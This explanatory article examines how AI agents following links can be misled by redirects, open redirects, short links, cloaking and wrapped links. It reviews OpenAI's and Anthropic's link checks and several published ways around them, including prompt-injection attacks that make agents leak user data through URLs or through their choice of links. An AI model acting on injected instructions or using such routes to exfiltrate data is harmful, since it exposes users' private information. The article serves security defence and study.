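# Should AI agents act on where a link claims to lead or on where it resolves?

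## What can differ between the link an agent reads and the page it gets?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for a user, such as opening pages, downloading files or filling in forms. Much of this work involves following links that agents find in search results, emails, documentation and other web pages. Before opening a link, an agent can read only the web address and any link text, such as "Installation guide". Together these form the claimed address. When the agent opens the link, the server may send back a page or forward the request to another address, possibly on a site owned by someone else. The resolved address is the one where the request finally ends.

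An agent can act on the address a link claims to lead to, or it can resolve the link and examine the destination before taking an action that matters, such as downloading a file or entering a password. But resolving the link requires a request, which itself reveals information. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that the site receives the full address requested and that websites commonly log it. If the address contains a customer number, the site has that number before the agent sees any page.

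People face the same risks when they click links, but they decide link by link. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Warns Malicious Links Could Undermine Agentic AI*, an agent may encounter dozens of links in a single task, and the decision to open each one can be automatic.

### What a web address identifies

Berners-Lee (2005), in *Uniform Resource Identifier (URI)*, divides an address into five components. Take this one:

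`https://docs.example.com/guides/install?lang=en#windows`

The scheme, `https`, selects the protocol. The authority, `docs.example.com`, names the server. The path, `/guides/install`, and the query, `lang=en`, specify what the client is requesting from that server. The fragment, `windows`, points to a place within the result.

The host is the part of a link that matters for trust, and it is easy to misread. It lies inside the authority, which runs from the double slash to the next slash, question mark or number sign and may also hold user information before an "@" sign. In `https://docs.example.com@files.example.net/install`, the host is `files.example.net`, and the familiar name before the "@" does not affect where the request goes. Berners-Lee noted that such text can imitate a trusted domain and advised applications to display it differently from the rest of the link. Look-alike letters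 cause a similar problem. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warns developers that a domain name with a Cyrillic "а" can look identical to one with a Latin "a".

An agent that reads the host correctly knows which server will answer first. The RFC Editor's *HTTP Semantics*, the standard for requests and responses on the web, treats a response as authoritative if the server named in the address has determined it to be the most appropriate one at that time. Under `https`, the client also verifies that the server's identity matches the host. But a redirect can be as authoritative a response as a page, and when the client follows one, it verifies the next server only against the next host name. If every check succeeds, the agent knows that each server was the one its address named, but not whether the last server has any connection to the first.

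### How a request ends up elsewhere

A redirect can take three forms, and they differ in how much the client has to do. The simplest is an HTTP 3xx response:

1. The client requests the claimed address.
2. The server returns a status code that begins with 3, along with a "Location" line containing another address.
3. The client requests that other address, usually without asking anyone. The standard permits this and does not require it.
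4. The client repeats the process until a server returns something other than a redirect.

Each forwarding step is called a hop, and the sequence of addresses is a redirect chain. Codes 301 and 308 mark a move as permanent, and 302 and 307 mark it as temporary. Under the RFC Editor's standard, clients should keep using the original address after a temporary redirect, because the destination may change. The code also affects what happens to a submitted form. According to its manual, curl, a widely used download program, switches to an ordinary page request after a 301, 302 or 303 but keeps the original method after a 307 or 308. An agent that submits a form to one host can therefore end up sending the contents to another, which is why the standard recommends care when redirecting such requests automatically.

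With an HTML refresh tag, the server returns an ordinary page, often with a success code. The page contains a tag such as `<meta http-equiv="refresh" content="0; url=https://example.com/new">`, where the number is the delay in seconds. To follow the redirect, the client must download the page, find the tag in its markup and make a second request. Software that looks only for 3xx responses and their Location headers stops at the first page. *Not Here, Go There* (Garg, Alam and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Internet Archive's crawler gave up on some addresses because the destination appeared only in a refresh tag.

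A JavaScript redirect works only if the client runs a script in the returned page, which then changes the browser's location. A simple fetch tool, which requests an address for the model and returns what the server sends, may download the script without running it. The chain then ends at the intermediate page, and no error appears. Searching the script for an address is unreliable because the script can assemble the destination from pieces. It can also forward visitors only under certain conditions, as Mozilla's guide *Redirections in HTTP* points out. Google's search crawler first crawls the address and later runs the JavaScript in a separate rendering service. A browser under program control does both at once. *How to Measure TLS, X.509 Certificates, and Web PKI* (Fotouhi Tehrani, Osterweil and colleagues, 2024) recommends one such tool, Puppeteer, for simulating what a user would experience,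 though it uses a relatively large amount of memory and computation.

One page can use several of these methods. According to Mozilla's guide, HTTP redirects happen first, then scripts that run during loading, then refresh tags, which wait until the page has loaded. So a tool that follows refresh tags but ignores scripts can land on a different page from a browser that started at the same address.

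Google's guide also says that site owners who can't set up any kind of redirect can, as a last resort, write "We moved!" on the old page and link to the new one. Most software does nothing with such a sentence, but a language model can read it and may well follow the link.

### Open redirects, short links and cloaking

An open redirect is a page that forwards visitors to any address named in the link, including addresses its site does not control. Sites run outgoing-link pages for ordinary reasons, such as counting clicks or telling visitors that they are about to leave. But if the page accepts any destination, the host in the claimed address can be genuine and reputable without indicating where the visitor will end up.

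A short link is a brief address from a shortening service that forwards to a longer address without showing it. Garg and colleagues give the example of a shorturl.at link that leads to a design file on Figma. A reader couldn't guess that destination from the host or the few characters after it.

Cloaking means serving different content at the same address depending on who or what appears to be requesting it. Website operators used it on search engines long before AI agents existed. In agent-targeted cloaking, the server gives AI agents a different page from the one their users would see. The server can try to detect agents from the User-Agent string, the line in a request that identifies the visitor's software, although the software can put anything there.

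### What a fetch tool returns to the model

A language model reaches the web through a fetch tool. The model writes out an address, and the tool requests it, turns the response into text, and adds that text to the model's input. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* describes a typical result, which contains the address ("The URL that was fetched"), the content, and the time of retrieval. The documentation does not mention redirects, so it is unclear from it whether the address field holds the claimed or the resolved address after a redirect. The result has no field for the hops in between. Other tools expose more. An unofficial reference for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on the documentation site Mintlify describes a tool that stops when a redirect leads to a different host and gives the model the new address, which the model must then request separately.

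The content can also be incomplete or out of date. Anthropic's tool does not support pages that JavaScript builds in the browser. *Key Findings for Claude’s Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted* records a test in which a long tutorial came back as a title, a preview notice and a placeholder for a menu. Claude noticed that the rest was missing. The tool also cuts off content that exceeds a length limit, if the developer sets one. It keeps copies of earlier results, so the text may be older than the page.

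An agent that works inside a browser misses fewer of these differences, but its mistakes can do more harm. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an agent that views pages, clicks and types in the user's own browser, with the user's context and data.

Text from a stranger's server ends up in front of the model alongside the user's request. This makes prompt injection possible, in which an AI model treats text in outside content as an instruction. Fortune (2025) quotes a comment that browsers with agents let content "shape behavior, not just be displayed". Reading the wrong page can therefore do damage even if the agent downloads nothing and fills in no form.

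### Three separate gaps

Redirects can make the address a link claims differ from the address it resolves to. A tool that follows every kind of redirect can give the agent the final address. A change of host is weak evidence of a problem. For example, Garg and colleagues found that teragram.com forwarded to a page at sas.com, which they attribute to a corporate acquisition.

Even when a link resolves to the right address, the agent may see a different page from the one its user would see. Cloaking is a hostile cause of this, but many causes are ordinary. When the archive crawler followed "share" buttons to Twitter, the site sent it to a login page because the crawler had no account. Location matters too, since the same domain name can lead to different servers depending on where the request comes from, and a fetch tool often runs in a data centre far from the user. Fotouhi Tehrani and colleagues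 warn that a cloud provider may mark a measurement program as a bot, and that the program's logs will then show no failure even though it has missed the true page. An agent marked as a bot in this way would likewise have no reason to doubt the page it gets.

Finally, the page the agent acts on can differ from the one it inspected. Security engineers call the interval between the check and the action a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. A site can alter a temporary redirect, a domain can pass to a new owner, and a stored copy can remain after the original page is gone. If the tool's result includes a retrieval time, the agent can see how old its information is, but not whether the page has changed since.

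### A documentation link, hop by hop

The example below uses domain names that internet standards set aside for documentation. A user asks an agent to install a reporting program. In a forum post the agent finds a link with the text "Installation guide" and this address:

`https://forum.example.com/out?to=https://short.example/k7`

Nobody in this chain of links means any harm. The forum is reputable, and `/out` is its page for outgoing links. The short link leads to a download page at `files.example.net`, where the program's makers now keep their instructions.

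| Stage | What comes back | What the agent knows |
|---|---|---|
| Before any request | Nothing | The link text, the forum's host name, and a second address inside the query. The forum probably forwards to `short.example`. What lies behind `k7` is unknown. |
| After requesting the forum's address | Code 302, Location `https://short.example/k7` | The forum does forward, and the next host is a shortening service. The destination is still unknown. |
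| After requesting the short link | Code 302, Location `https://files.example.net/setup` | The next host has no visible connection with the forum. Another redirect may follow. |
| After requesting the download page | Code 200 and a page with instructions and a download button | The HTTP redirects have ended. The agent has the page as this server sent it to this visitor at this moment. It has not seen the file behind the button. |

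An allow-list is a list of sites or addresses that an agent may open without further approval. If the list contained `forum.example.com` and the software checked it only before the first request, the agent would reach `files.example.net` even though no one had approved that site.

The table also applies only to a tool that shows the model every hop. If the tool followed the chain silently and returned only text, the agent would go from the first row to the contents of the last and might still attribute the page to the forum. If the forum had forwarded its visitors with JavaScript, a tool that runs no scripts would have returned a success code and a notice such as "You are leaving this site".

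The other two gaps remain even when the agent sees the whole chain. The download page might offer a Windows installer to the user's browser but only a list of files to an unrecognised fetch tool, and the agent's summary would then puzzle the user. If the agent reads the page at ten o'clock, waits for the user's approval and reopens the short link at noon, the makers may have pointed the link at a newer release. The agent would then install a version whose page it had never read.

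## How often do links lead elsewhere, and how are redirects and short links abused?

Redirects like the ones in the forum example are common on the web. In June 2023, Garg and colleagues requested 27.3 million addresses that the Internet Archive had first saved between 1996 and 2021. They requested each address once, and about 40% returned a redirect. About 11 million of those addresses still redirected in September, when the team requested them again and followed each chain of redirects for up to ten hops.

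Of the 11 million chains, 6.9 million ended after one redirect and 2 million after two, and only 0.42% went beyond four. The crawler abandoned 6,068 addresses that were still redirecting at the tenth hop. Half of the chains ended in an error, most often "not found". That half includes about 1.5 million redirects the crawler couldn't follow, some of them refresh tags, so the true share of dead ends is probably a little lower.

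About 9.5 million chains came to a definite end, either a page or an error. Garg and colleagues compared the first address in each chain with the last:

| Where the chain ended | Addresses | Share of the 9.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| The same address in the site's preferred form | 6 million | 63% |
| A different page on the same host | 1.25 million | 13% |
| A different subdomain of the same domain | 0.86 million | 9% |
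| A new domain | 1.45 million | 15% |

The first row covers routine redirects. In 4.6 million cases the server moved the visitor from HTTP to HTTPS, and most of the others added or removed "www". Even a long chain can be routine. One address on the app review site 148apps.com took four hops to reach the same page, switching between HTTP and HTTPS along the way.

An agent that treated every redirect as suspicious would stop at two in five of these addresses and learn little. A redirect is evidence of harm only to the extent that harmful links redirect more often than harmless ones. If 40% of harmless links redirect, a redirect would multiply the odds of harm by only 2.5 even if every harmful link redirected. A redirect to a different domain is stronger evidence, because only about 5% of the 27.3 million addresses led to one, but it raises the odds by a factor of 19 at most. If one link in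 10,000 were harmful, a link that ended on a different domain would still be harmless at least 99.8% of the time.

These percentages come from old addresses, which have had years to move or expire, so links in fresh search results may redirect less often. But the crawler also missed some redirects that a browser would have followed. For example, Google's home page redirected to HTTPS in a browser but not in curl. The researchers did not test the destinations for malware or phishing, in which a page imitates a trusted site to collect passwords.

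Garg and colleagues found many redirects that led somewhere other than the link indicated. Old newspaper addresses led to the home page of USA Today. Expired domains led to advertisements from the companies that had registered them, and 1,242 addresses on 323 domains all led to one online pharmacy. Another 489 addresses led to the music video for "Never Gonna Give You Up", a well-known internet prank. Addresses on 77 domains redirected to 127.0.0.1, which every computer uses to refer to itself. Site owners do this to disable a link, but Garg and colleagues note that it can also indicate an attack on the machine that follows the link.

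The destinations included 62,000 custom error pages, and 47% of them returned a success code. An agent therefore can't rely on that code either, and has to read the page to find out that it is an error page.

### Open redirects

Shue, Kalafut and Gupta, in *Exploitable Redirects on the Web*, made an early count of open redirects in 2008. They crawled about 2.5 million pages from three starting points: popular sites, random entries in a public web directory, and hosts that people in their university department had looked up during one week. They then narrowed the links down:

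1. Out of roughly 140 million links, they kept those with a second web address inside the query. These made up between 0.9% and 1.7% of the links in each crawl, and 815,779 remained after the team removed duplicates.
2. They requested each of these links and found that 557,646 redirected.
3. They kept the redirects that ended at the address in the query, and were able to test 161,142 of them.
4. They replaced the address in the query with that of their own test page. In 128,058 cases, or 79%, the server forwarded them to it.

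The 79% covers only redirects that visibly took their destination from the link, not all redirects or all links. Most of that group had no protection, and popular sites did slightly worse than the rest, at 83%. Another 2,346 redirects had some protection, but simple changes to the link defeated it.

The 2008 study covered only HTTP redirects, but by February 2025 many sites were forwarding visitors with JavaScript. That month, Khodayari, Glauber and Pellegrino returned to the question at a security conference with *Do (Not) Follow the White Rabbit*. The study used pages collected in October 2022 from the 10,000 most popular sites and analysed 339,267 of them in depth. Its system, STORK, modelled each page's code and looked for routes by which a value that an outsider can set, such as part of the address, reaches an instruction that sends the browser elsewhere. It found 25,990 possible routes.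 To remove false alarms, STORK tried each one in a real browser and kept only those that took the browser to the researchers' own server, which left 20,898 cases on 623 sites.

The in-depth analysis took about 35 minutes of computing per page, too slow for everything else the researchers wanted to check. They therefore extracted 184 patterns from the addresses of confirmed cases and from older vulnerability reports, then searched for them in their remaining pages, Google's results and the Internet Archive. This produced about 214,000 candidate addresses. Browser tests confirmed 375 more open redirects on 326 sites. Servers, rather than scripts, performed nearly half of these redirects.

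Altogether, 872 of the 10,000 popular sites (8.7%) had at least one open redirect. A site counts even if only one obscure page has the flaw. The figure is a minimum, because the pattern search missed 76% of the cases on 50 sites where the researchers compared the two methods.

Only about two in every 1,000 candidate addresses turned out to be open, far below the 2008 rate, but the two rates aren't comparable. In 2008 the researchers tested only links that had already forwarded them, without stopping, to the address in the query. The later candidates only resembled known cases, and many belonged to sites that check the destination or show a notice first. An agent that finds a second address inside a link has reason to expect forwarding, but the address doesn't show that the site will forward visitors anywhere an attacker likes.

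### Why the low severity rating is disputed

Companies that pay outsiders for reports of security flaws often pay nothing for an open redirect. Khodayari and colleagues cite the programmes at Google and Microsoft as examples. Companies usually reason that an attacker can use the flaw to disguise a link to another site but does no direct harm to the site that has it. When the researchers confirmed an open redirect in DoubleClick, Google's advertising service, they learned that Google already knew about it and had decided not to fix it.

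They object that an attacker can sometimes turn a redirect performed by a script into an attack on the site itself. They tested three such attacks, including cross-site scripting, in which the attacker's code runs in the visitor's browser as though it belonged to the trusted site. Cross-site scripting worked in 1,929 of the 21,273 cases, or 9%.

The researchers had to test the other two attacks by hand, so they took up to two cases from each site, 1,744 in total. In 42 (2.4%), they could make a visitor's browser send the site a request the visitor had not intended. On the fiction site WebNovel, such a request could change account settings. In three cases they could obtain sensitive data, which on the social network ok.ru was enough to take over an account.

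The paper's headline figure is that over 11.5% of open redirects allow something worse, but this adds a rate for all cases to rates for the much smaller sample. "Roughly one in ten" is a safer reading. The count of sites is more reliable, with the researchers building a working attack for 332 of the 872, or 38%.

Site owners mostly acted as though the low rating were right. By publication, 49 of the 332 sites whose owners were shown a more serious attack had fixed the flaw, compared with 18 of the 540 sites where the researchers had found only the redirect. The researchers began notifying the second group later, in January 2024, which may explain part of the difference.

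Much of this argument does not apply to agents. The programmes rate harm to the site that has the flaw, whereas the risk for an agent is that a host it recognises may forward it to one it doesn't. By rating the flaw low, the programmes tolerate this use. Since owners have little reason to fix a plain open redirect, agents should expect to keep finding them on reputable sites.

The defences that sites use were mostly designed for people. Khodayari and colleagues examined 4,000 sites that had a matching address but no open redirect. About 54% showed visitors a notice before forwarding them, and 26% checked the destination. Most of the notices required a click or some typing, but about 15% forwarded visitors automatically after a delay. A notice works only if whoever reads it thinks about the destination, and an agent in a browser may press "Continue" as just the next step in its task.

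### Forwarding services that work as designed

*Comprehensive List of User Deception Techniques in Emails* (Veit, Mossano and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of redirect that attackers can abuse on trusted sites. Some sites have an open redirect by mistake, while others run a redirect page on purpose and may only partly prevent its misuse. In either case, an email program shows the trusted domain when the reader hovers over the link, and the real destination appears later in the address, encoded in a form that few people can read.

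One of the more than twenty kinds of deceptive link in the catalogue reverses this trick. An attacker can put the name of a trusted site in their own address, preceded by words that suggest a redirect to it. The link appears to pass through an unknown host to a familiar one, but it never leaves the attacker's site. An agent that searches a link for a second address may therefore miss a real destination because it is encoded, or accept one that the link never leads to.

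Veit and colleagues describe how each technique works but do not assess how effective or harmful it is. Evidence that criminals use forwarding services has to come from reports of particular campaigns. *Global Phishing Campaign Abuses Google Infrastructure to Evade Security and Steal Credentials* (Kathir, 2026) describes a large operation that sent victims through several trusted Google services in succession to personalised pages that collected passwords. Routing the links this way got the messages past email security. An agent that approved links by their first host would also have approved these.

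In 2012 the US government ran an official short domain, 1.usa.gov, with the shortening service Bitly. According to *Exploration of gaps in Bitly's spam detection and relevant counter measures* (Gupta, 2014), spammers exploited open redirects on a federal site to make 1.usa.gov links that led to a work-from-home scam. The links received 43,049 clicks from 124 countries within a week. The visible domain was a real government address, so checking it would not have revealed the scam.

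### Short links

Published rates of short-link abuse range from 0.05% to about 80%, partly because the researchers sampled different things. Most of the detailed measurements are about a decade old. In the table below, the first three rows come from Gupta, Aggarwal and Kumaraguru (2014), in *bit.ly/malicious*, and the last three from Boers and Diepeveen (2016), in *(Aster)-picking through the pieces of short URL services*. Both papers cite a 2012 study by Klien and Strohmaier, which found that about 80% of links from one service, qr.cx, were related to spam.

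| Sample | Finding | The rate is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| 142,660 phishing links that an industry group listed between October 2013 and March 2014 | 216 were Bitly links (0.15%) | Reported phishing links |
| 2,872 Bitly links to phishing pages on that list | Bitly gave no warning on 2,490 (87%) | Bitly links that others already knew to be harmful |
| 34,802 Bitly links from tweets in February and March 2014 | The researchers labelled 8,000 malicious (23%) | Bitly links in a sample of tweets |
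| 1,377,969 random TinyURL links, January 2016 | 71,248 were malicious (5.17%) | All TinyURL links |
| 5,915 random Bitly links, January 2016 | 3 were malicious (0.05%) | All Bitly links |
| 4,122 random goo.gl links, January 2016 | 4 were malicious (0.10%) | All goo.gl links |

The 0.15% in the first row probably understates the role of short links in phishing, because the industry group's list mostly contained full addresses. When Gupta and colleagues checked whether Bitly links already existed for those addresses, their total rose from 216 to 2,872. A list of known phishing addresses can therefore miss the short links that lead to them.

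The 23% figure for tweets depends on a broad definition of "malicious". The researchers counted a link as malicious if Bitly showed a warning on it or if any one of several blocklists flagged it, including one that combined 52 scanners. This rule likely produced some false alarms. Still, the sample consists of links that people had recently posted, so it is closer to what an agent finds on social media than a random sample of all the links a service has ever issued.

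Boers and Diepeveen generated short codes at random, kept the ones that led somewhere, and checked the destinations against blocklists from Google, Spamhaus and PhishTank. Bitly and goo.gl limited how fast they could do this, so those two samples are small and their rates are based on three and four links.

TinyURL's 5.17% is more reliable, but the service had already disabled 70,302 of the 71,248 malicious links behind that figure. Anyone who opened a disabled link saw a notice that its creator had broken the terms of service. Only 946 links, or 0.07% of the sample, still forwarded visitors to a blocklisted site. The 5.17% reflects abuse over the service's lifetime, so 0.07% is closer to the danger that remained for a visitor.

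Bitly gave Gupta and colleagues the largest data set of the period, 763,160 links on which it had shown warnings in October 2013. Every link was already suspicious, so the set can't be used to estimate a rate of abuse, but it is useful for judging the warnings. Bitly did not delete the links, and visitors could click through the warnings. Of the 1,000 links that had triggered the most warnings, 352 were still receiving clicks in 2014.

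Even Bitly's overall flagging rate is uncertain, because sources differ on the number of new links. Bitly said it flagged two to three million links a week. That is about 0.4% to 0.5% of new links if there were 80 million a day, as in Gupta's thesis, or about 0.03% to 0.04% if there were a billion a day, as in the later paper.

Some shortening services add a risk by showing an advertisement before they forward the visitor. Nikiforakis, Maggi and colleagues (2014), in *Stranger Danger*, studied ten of these services, which pay users for each click on their links. None of the ten prevented an advertisement from redirecting the browser tab to a page of the advertiser's choice. A visitor could therefore end up on a phishing page even if the person who created the short link was honest. The researchers also found users who passed one link through several of these services to earn several commissions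 from each click, so a long chain of redirects can exist only to make money.

### Old short links and recent abuse

The content behind a short link can also change after someone creates the link. In the 2016 study, more than half of the 948 blocklisted links that the shortening services had missed led to asterpix.com. It was a video-sharing site when people first shortened its addresses, around 2009, but by 2015 Google was listing it as a source of malware, even though the short links had not changed. In 2009, attackers broke into the shortening service cli.gs and changed the destinations of 2.2 million links, according to Nikiforakis and colleagues.

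In November 2026, Arntz (2026) reported in *Hijacked Bitly links turn old brand posts into offensive redirects* that Bitly links in old social media posts by McDonald's, Burger King and other companies had begun leading to unrelated Wikipedia pages. The posts came from the companies' real accounts, so checking who had published the links would not have helped.

Scammers still rely on short links in text messages. *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses*, a 2026 review, calls them a common strategy and adds that many people now recognise a short link in a text as a warning sign. *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* (2025) examined scam texts that phone users had reported and found that scammers abused the shortening services bit.ly and t.ly most. Short links help scammers evade security software, and only the shortening service can take the links down.

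This ranking covers links that people had reported as scams, so it doesn't show how likely a given bit.ly link is to be harmful. A popular service can top the list even if nearly all its links are harmless. An agent that refused all short links would avoid these scams, but it would also refuse many ordinary links.

### When a security service rewrites the link

Some companies protect their employees' email by rewriting every link in incoming messages to point to a security vendor's server. When someone clicks, the server checks the original destination and forwards the person if it finds nothing wrong. Cloudflare's *Attackers abusing Proofpoint & Intermedia link wrapping to deliver phishing payloads* describes how criminals used these rewritten links for phishing. Crouse (2025), in *Attackers Use Proofpoint and Intermedia Link Wrapping to Hide Malicious URLs*, dates the campaigns to June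 and July 2025.

The method required access to an email account that already had the protection. Cloudflare reports that in the Proofpoint cases, attackers took over such accounts and probably used them to "launder" their links. The security service rewrote each harmful link, and the attackers then sent out the version that carried the vendor's name. The links led to imitations of Microsoft's Office 365 sign-in page. Cloudflare thinks people are much more likely to click on a rewritten link than on the bare phishing address.

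Attackers often put the harmful address through a link-shortening service and then had the security service rewrite the short link, according to Daily Security Review's *Attackers Abuse Link-Wrapping Services to Steal Microsoft 365 Credentials*. Anyone who decoded the rewritten link would have found only the short link.

The vendor still checked the link when someone clicked it, but could block only destinations its scanner had already identified as harmful. Until the scanner identified the phishing page, the rewritten link had a reputable host and still led to that page.

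These reports show that criminals use the method, but not how often rewritten links are harmful. The rate is probably low, since the services rewrite ordinary links as well. As a result, every link an agent sees in a protected mailbox begins with the same vendor's host, whether it leads to a colleague's document or a phishing page, so the host doesn't show where the link goes. TechRadar's *Hackers are stealing Microsoft 365 accounts by abusing link-wrapping services* notes that Proofpoint's rewritten links contain the original address in encoded form, so an agent could sometimes recover it before making a request. An agent that instead put the vendor's host on its allow-list would approve every destination that the vendor's scanner did not yet block.

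## What do deployed agents check before they open a link?

Besides allow-lists, AI companies have published several ways to check a link before an agent opens it, which differ mainly in what they examine. OpenAI compares the whole address with a record of public web pages. Anthropic's web fetch tool checks where the agent got the address. Claude Code looks up the host in a blocklist and stops when a redirect leads to a different host.

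Most of these checks exist to prevent data exfiltration, in which an attacker gets private information out of an agent. OpenAI explains that an attacker can use a prompt injection to persuade an agent to add something private, such as the user's email address, to a link and then open it. The attacker then reads the email address in the server's log. The user may not notice, because the request can happen in the background while the agent loads an image or previews a link. A check that prevents every such leak could still let the agent open a phishing page.

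### Lists of approved domains

The simplest check is an allow-list of domains, which considers only the host.

ChatGPT began checking addresses in December 2023. Before then, a prompt injection could make it display an image from any server, with private data in the image's address. The software developer Simon Willison, in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, called the fix "a bit weird". OpenAI still allowed images from other sites, but ChatGPT's interface now checked with an OpenAI server that each address was safe before displaying the image.

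OpenAI called the check url_safe. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger recalls reporting the underlying problem in early 2023. Rehberger writes that it was unclear how url_safe classified addresses as safe, and that some versions of ChatGPT, including the Mac and iPhone apps, did not have the check.

The security company Tenable found by experiment that ChatGPT's link check always accepted addresses on bing.com (*OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass*). Bing's search results use bing.com links that forward to the listed sites. Tenable describes these links as "essentially an open redirect as a service". An attacker whose site appeared in the results therefore had a link that ChatGPT would accept, whatever was on the site.

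Tenable sent OpenAI its full report on December 10, 2024, and OpenAI acknowledged it the same day. On January 3, 2025, OpenAI added another person to the conversation. Tenable then asked for an update five more times, most recently on March 4, and its timeline shows no reply. When Tenable published the advisory, it rated the flaw medium severity and listed it as unresolved.

Rehberger, who demonstrated other ways around url_safe at Black Hat Europe in 2024, writes that OpenAI strengthened the check around August 2025 and that this stopped those attacks. His account does not cover Bing links, but under the design OpenAI described in January 2026, a bing.com host is no longer enough. The check covers the complete address, so a Bing link could pass only if OpenAI's crawler had already recorded that exact link.

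OpenAI now gives redirects as one reason not to rely on lists of trusted sites. The other is that people visit far more sites than any list contains. A strict list produces frequent warnings, and people who see too many learn to click through without thinking.

Domain lists have also failed when no redirect was involved. Claude Code has a list of documentation sites that it may open without asking the user. Early versions checked only whether an address began with an approved name, according to NIST's *CVE-2026-24052 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws. Under such a rule, approval for `docs.example.com` would also cover `docs.example.com.example.net`, which belongs to whoever controls `example.net`. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.111.

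The same list also included the whole of huggingface.co, where members of the public can publish AI models. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, explains that an attacker could direct the agent to files the attacker had published there. The site counted each request as a download, and the attacker could use those counts to get information out. The flaw affected versions from 0.2.54 until 2.1.163. The host was genuine and the software identified it correctly, but approving it also approved pages published by strangers.

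Even a company's own domain can be unsafe to allow. Claude Cowork, another Anthropic agent, limited outgoing traffic to a list of domains that included the one for Anthropic's developer API. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) reports that the security firm Prompt Armor found a way to make the agent upload a user's files through that domain to the attacker's Anthropic account.

Checking every hop in the redirect chain would have stopped the Bing links, unless the sites behind them were also on the list, but it would not have prevented the other three failures. Comparing host names exactly fixes the look-alike problem, and approving only particular sections of a site would have helped with Hugging Face. Neither would have protected Claude Cowork, because the attacker and the user both had accounts at the same legitimate address. A domain list works best for sites where one organisation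 controls every page and nobody else can receive data.

### OpenAI's index of public addresses

OpenAI's January 2026 design does not ask whether a site is reputable. It relies on the idea that an address is unlikely to contain a user's private data if it was already public independently of that user's conversation. The check works as follows:

1. A crawler visits public web pages and records the addresses it finds, much as a search engine does. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
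2. Before an agent opens an address automatically, the software looks for that exact address in the crawler's record.
3. If the address is there, the agent opens it without asking.
4. If it isn't, the software either tells the agent to try a different website or warns the user. The warning explains that the link is unverified and may include information from the conversation. The user can still open it.

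If the crawler has recorded `https://example.com/guide`, the agent may open that page. If a prompt injection causes the agent to add the user's name to the end of the address, the new address no longer matches any in the record. A list of allowed domains that included `example.com` would have allowed both requests because the host is the same.

Addresses that the user types are an exception. As Rehberger understands it, ChatGPT treats them as safe for the rest of that conversation, so a user can still ask about a page the crawler has never seen.

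OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) calls the mechanism Safe Url. It also covers pages and bookmarks that the agent opens in the Atlas browser, and searches and page visits in Deep Research, ChatGPT's tool for longer investigations. When the software detects that a request would send information from the conversation to an outside party, it either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way.

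In the same post, OpenAI explains why it wants a check outside the model. Some companies sell filters that try to recognise prompt injections before the model reads them, but OpenAI considers this as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. OpenAI reports that in most of the cases it knows of, the model's safety training makes it refuse. But one attack that outside researchers reported in 2025 worked in half of OpenAI's tests when the user made a particular request. Safe Url is for cases where the attack has already worked on the model. It doesn't need to recognise the attack, because it checks only the request that would result.

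OpenAI claims only that the design should prevent an agent from "quietly leaking user-specific data through the URL itself". Data can still leave if the user sees a warning and continues. OpenAI says the check does not establish that a page is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions, or that the site won't try to manipulate the user. Phishing pages are often public, so a crawler can record them, and an agent may then open them automatically.

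OpenAI's post does not explain what happens when a recorded address redirects. This may matter less than it seems for the narrow guarantee, because the server chooses the next address using what it received, and a request for a public address contains nothing from the conversation. A redirect therefore can't reveal what the agent has just learned from the user's documents. It is less clear that redirects are safe in a browser where the user is logged in, because the site recognises the user and could put something from their account into the address it forwards to.

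The owner of a short link can redirect it to a new destination while the link stays in the crawler's record. The claimed address would still match exactly, but the software would learn nothing about the new destination from that match. If the software repeated the check at every redirect, it would at least establish that the crawler had seen each address before.

Requiring an exact match also causes false alarms. A new page may not be in the record yet, and a link to a private document should never be there. Rewritten links in a company mailbox probably trigger warnings too, since they usually appear only in private messages. OpenAI criticised domain lists for training people to ignore warnings, but its own design could have the same effect on users who work with many private links. OpenAI does not report in its posts how often the warning appears, although it describes such cases as rare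 in the March post.

Rehberger's main objection is that whoever runs a site can learn information from which permitted addresses an agent chooses to open. According to Rehberger, OpenAI acknowledges this in the technical paper that accompanies the design, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*.

The amount that can leak depends on how many addresses the agent can choose from and how many requests it makes. A choice among n addresses conveys at most log₂ n bits, so one choice among 1,000 conveys about ten bits, or roughly two letters of text. That is far less than an attacker could get by putting a document title in an address, but it adds up if the agent makes many requests.

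Embrace The Red proposes two ways to slow such a leak. The software could keep each response for a few minutes, so that repeated requests in that time would not reach the site, or it could refuse to open the same address twice in a session. Both would still allow a limited leak, because the site would see the first visit to each address. Rehberger had not recently tested whether OpenAI already does either.

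OpenAI's teams may also fail to include the check in every product, since the earlier version was missing from some apps. Rehberger still calls the new design a significant improvement, and that seems right for the problem it addresses, because an attacker can no longer invent an address during the conversation and have the agent open it unnoticed.

### Anthropic's rule about where an address came from

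Anthropic addresses the same leak without a crawler. Its web fetch tool can open an address only if that address has already appeared in the conversation. Anthropic tells developers that the address can come from the user's messages, results from tools the developer runs, or results from earlier searches or fetches. The tool won't open an address that Claude composed itself, or one from certain other tools, such as the one that runs code, because Claude could use those tools to build an address indirectly.

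This rule produces fewer false alarms than an index. If a user pastes a link to a page that went online a minute ago, the tool can open it. But the rule also gives outsiders more influence, because anyone whose page the agent reads can add addresses to the conversation.

When Anthropic introduced the tool in September 2025, Willison (2025) noticed that it did not open only links from the user's own messages, a restriction that would have kept outsiders from adding any. Willison concluded "Unfortunately this isn't quite that smart" after reading further, having first thought the tool had this restriction.

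The difference mattered in July 2026. *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (Willison, 2026) describes an attack by Ayush Paul on Claude's chat product. A page Claude fetched contained further links, and Claude's choices among them revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Every request complied with the rule, because each address had appeared in a page Claude had already read.

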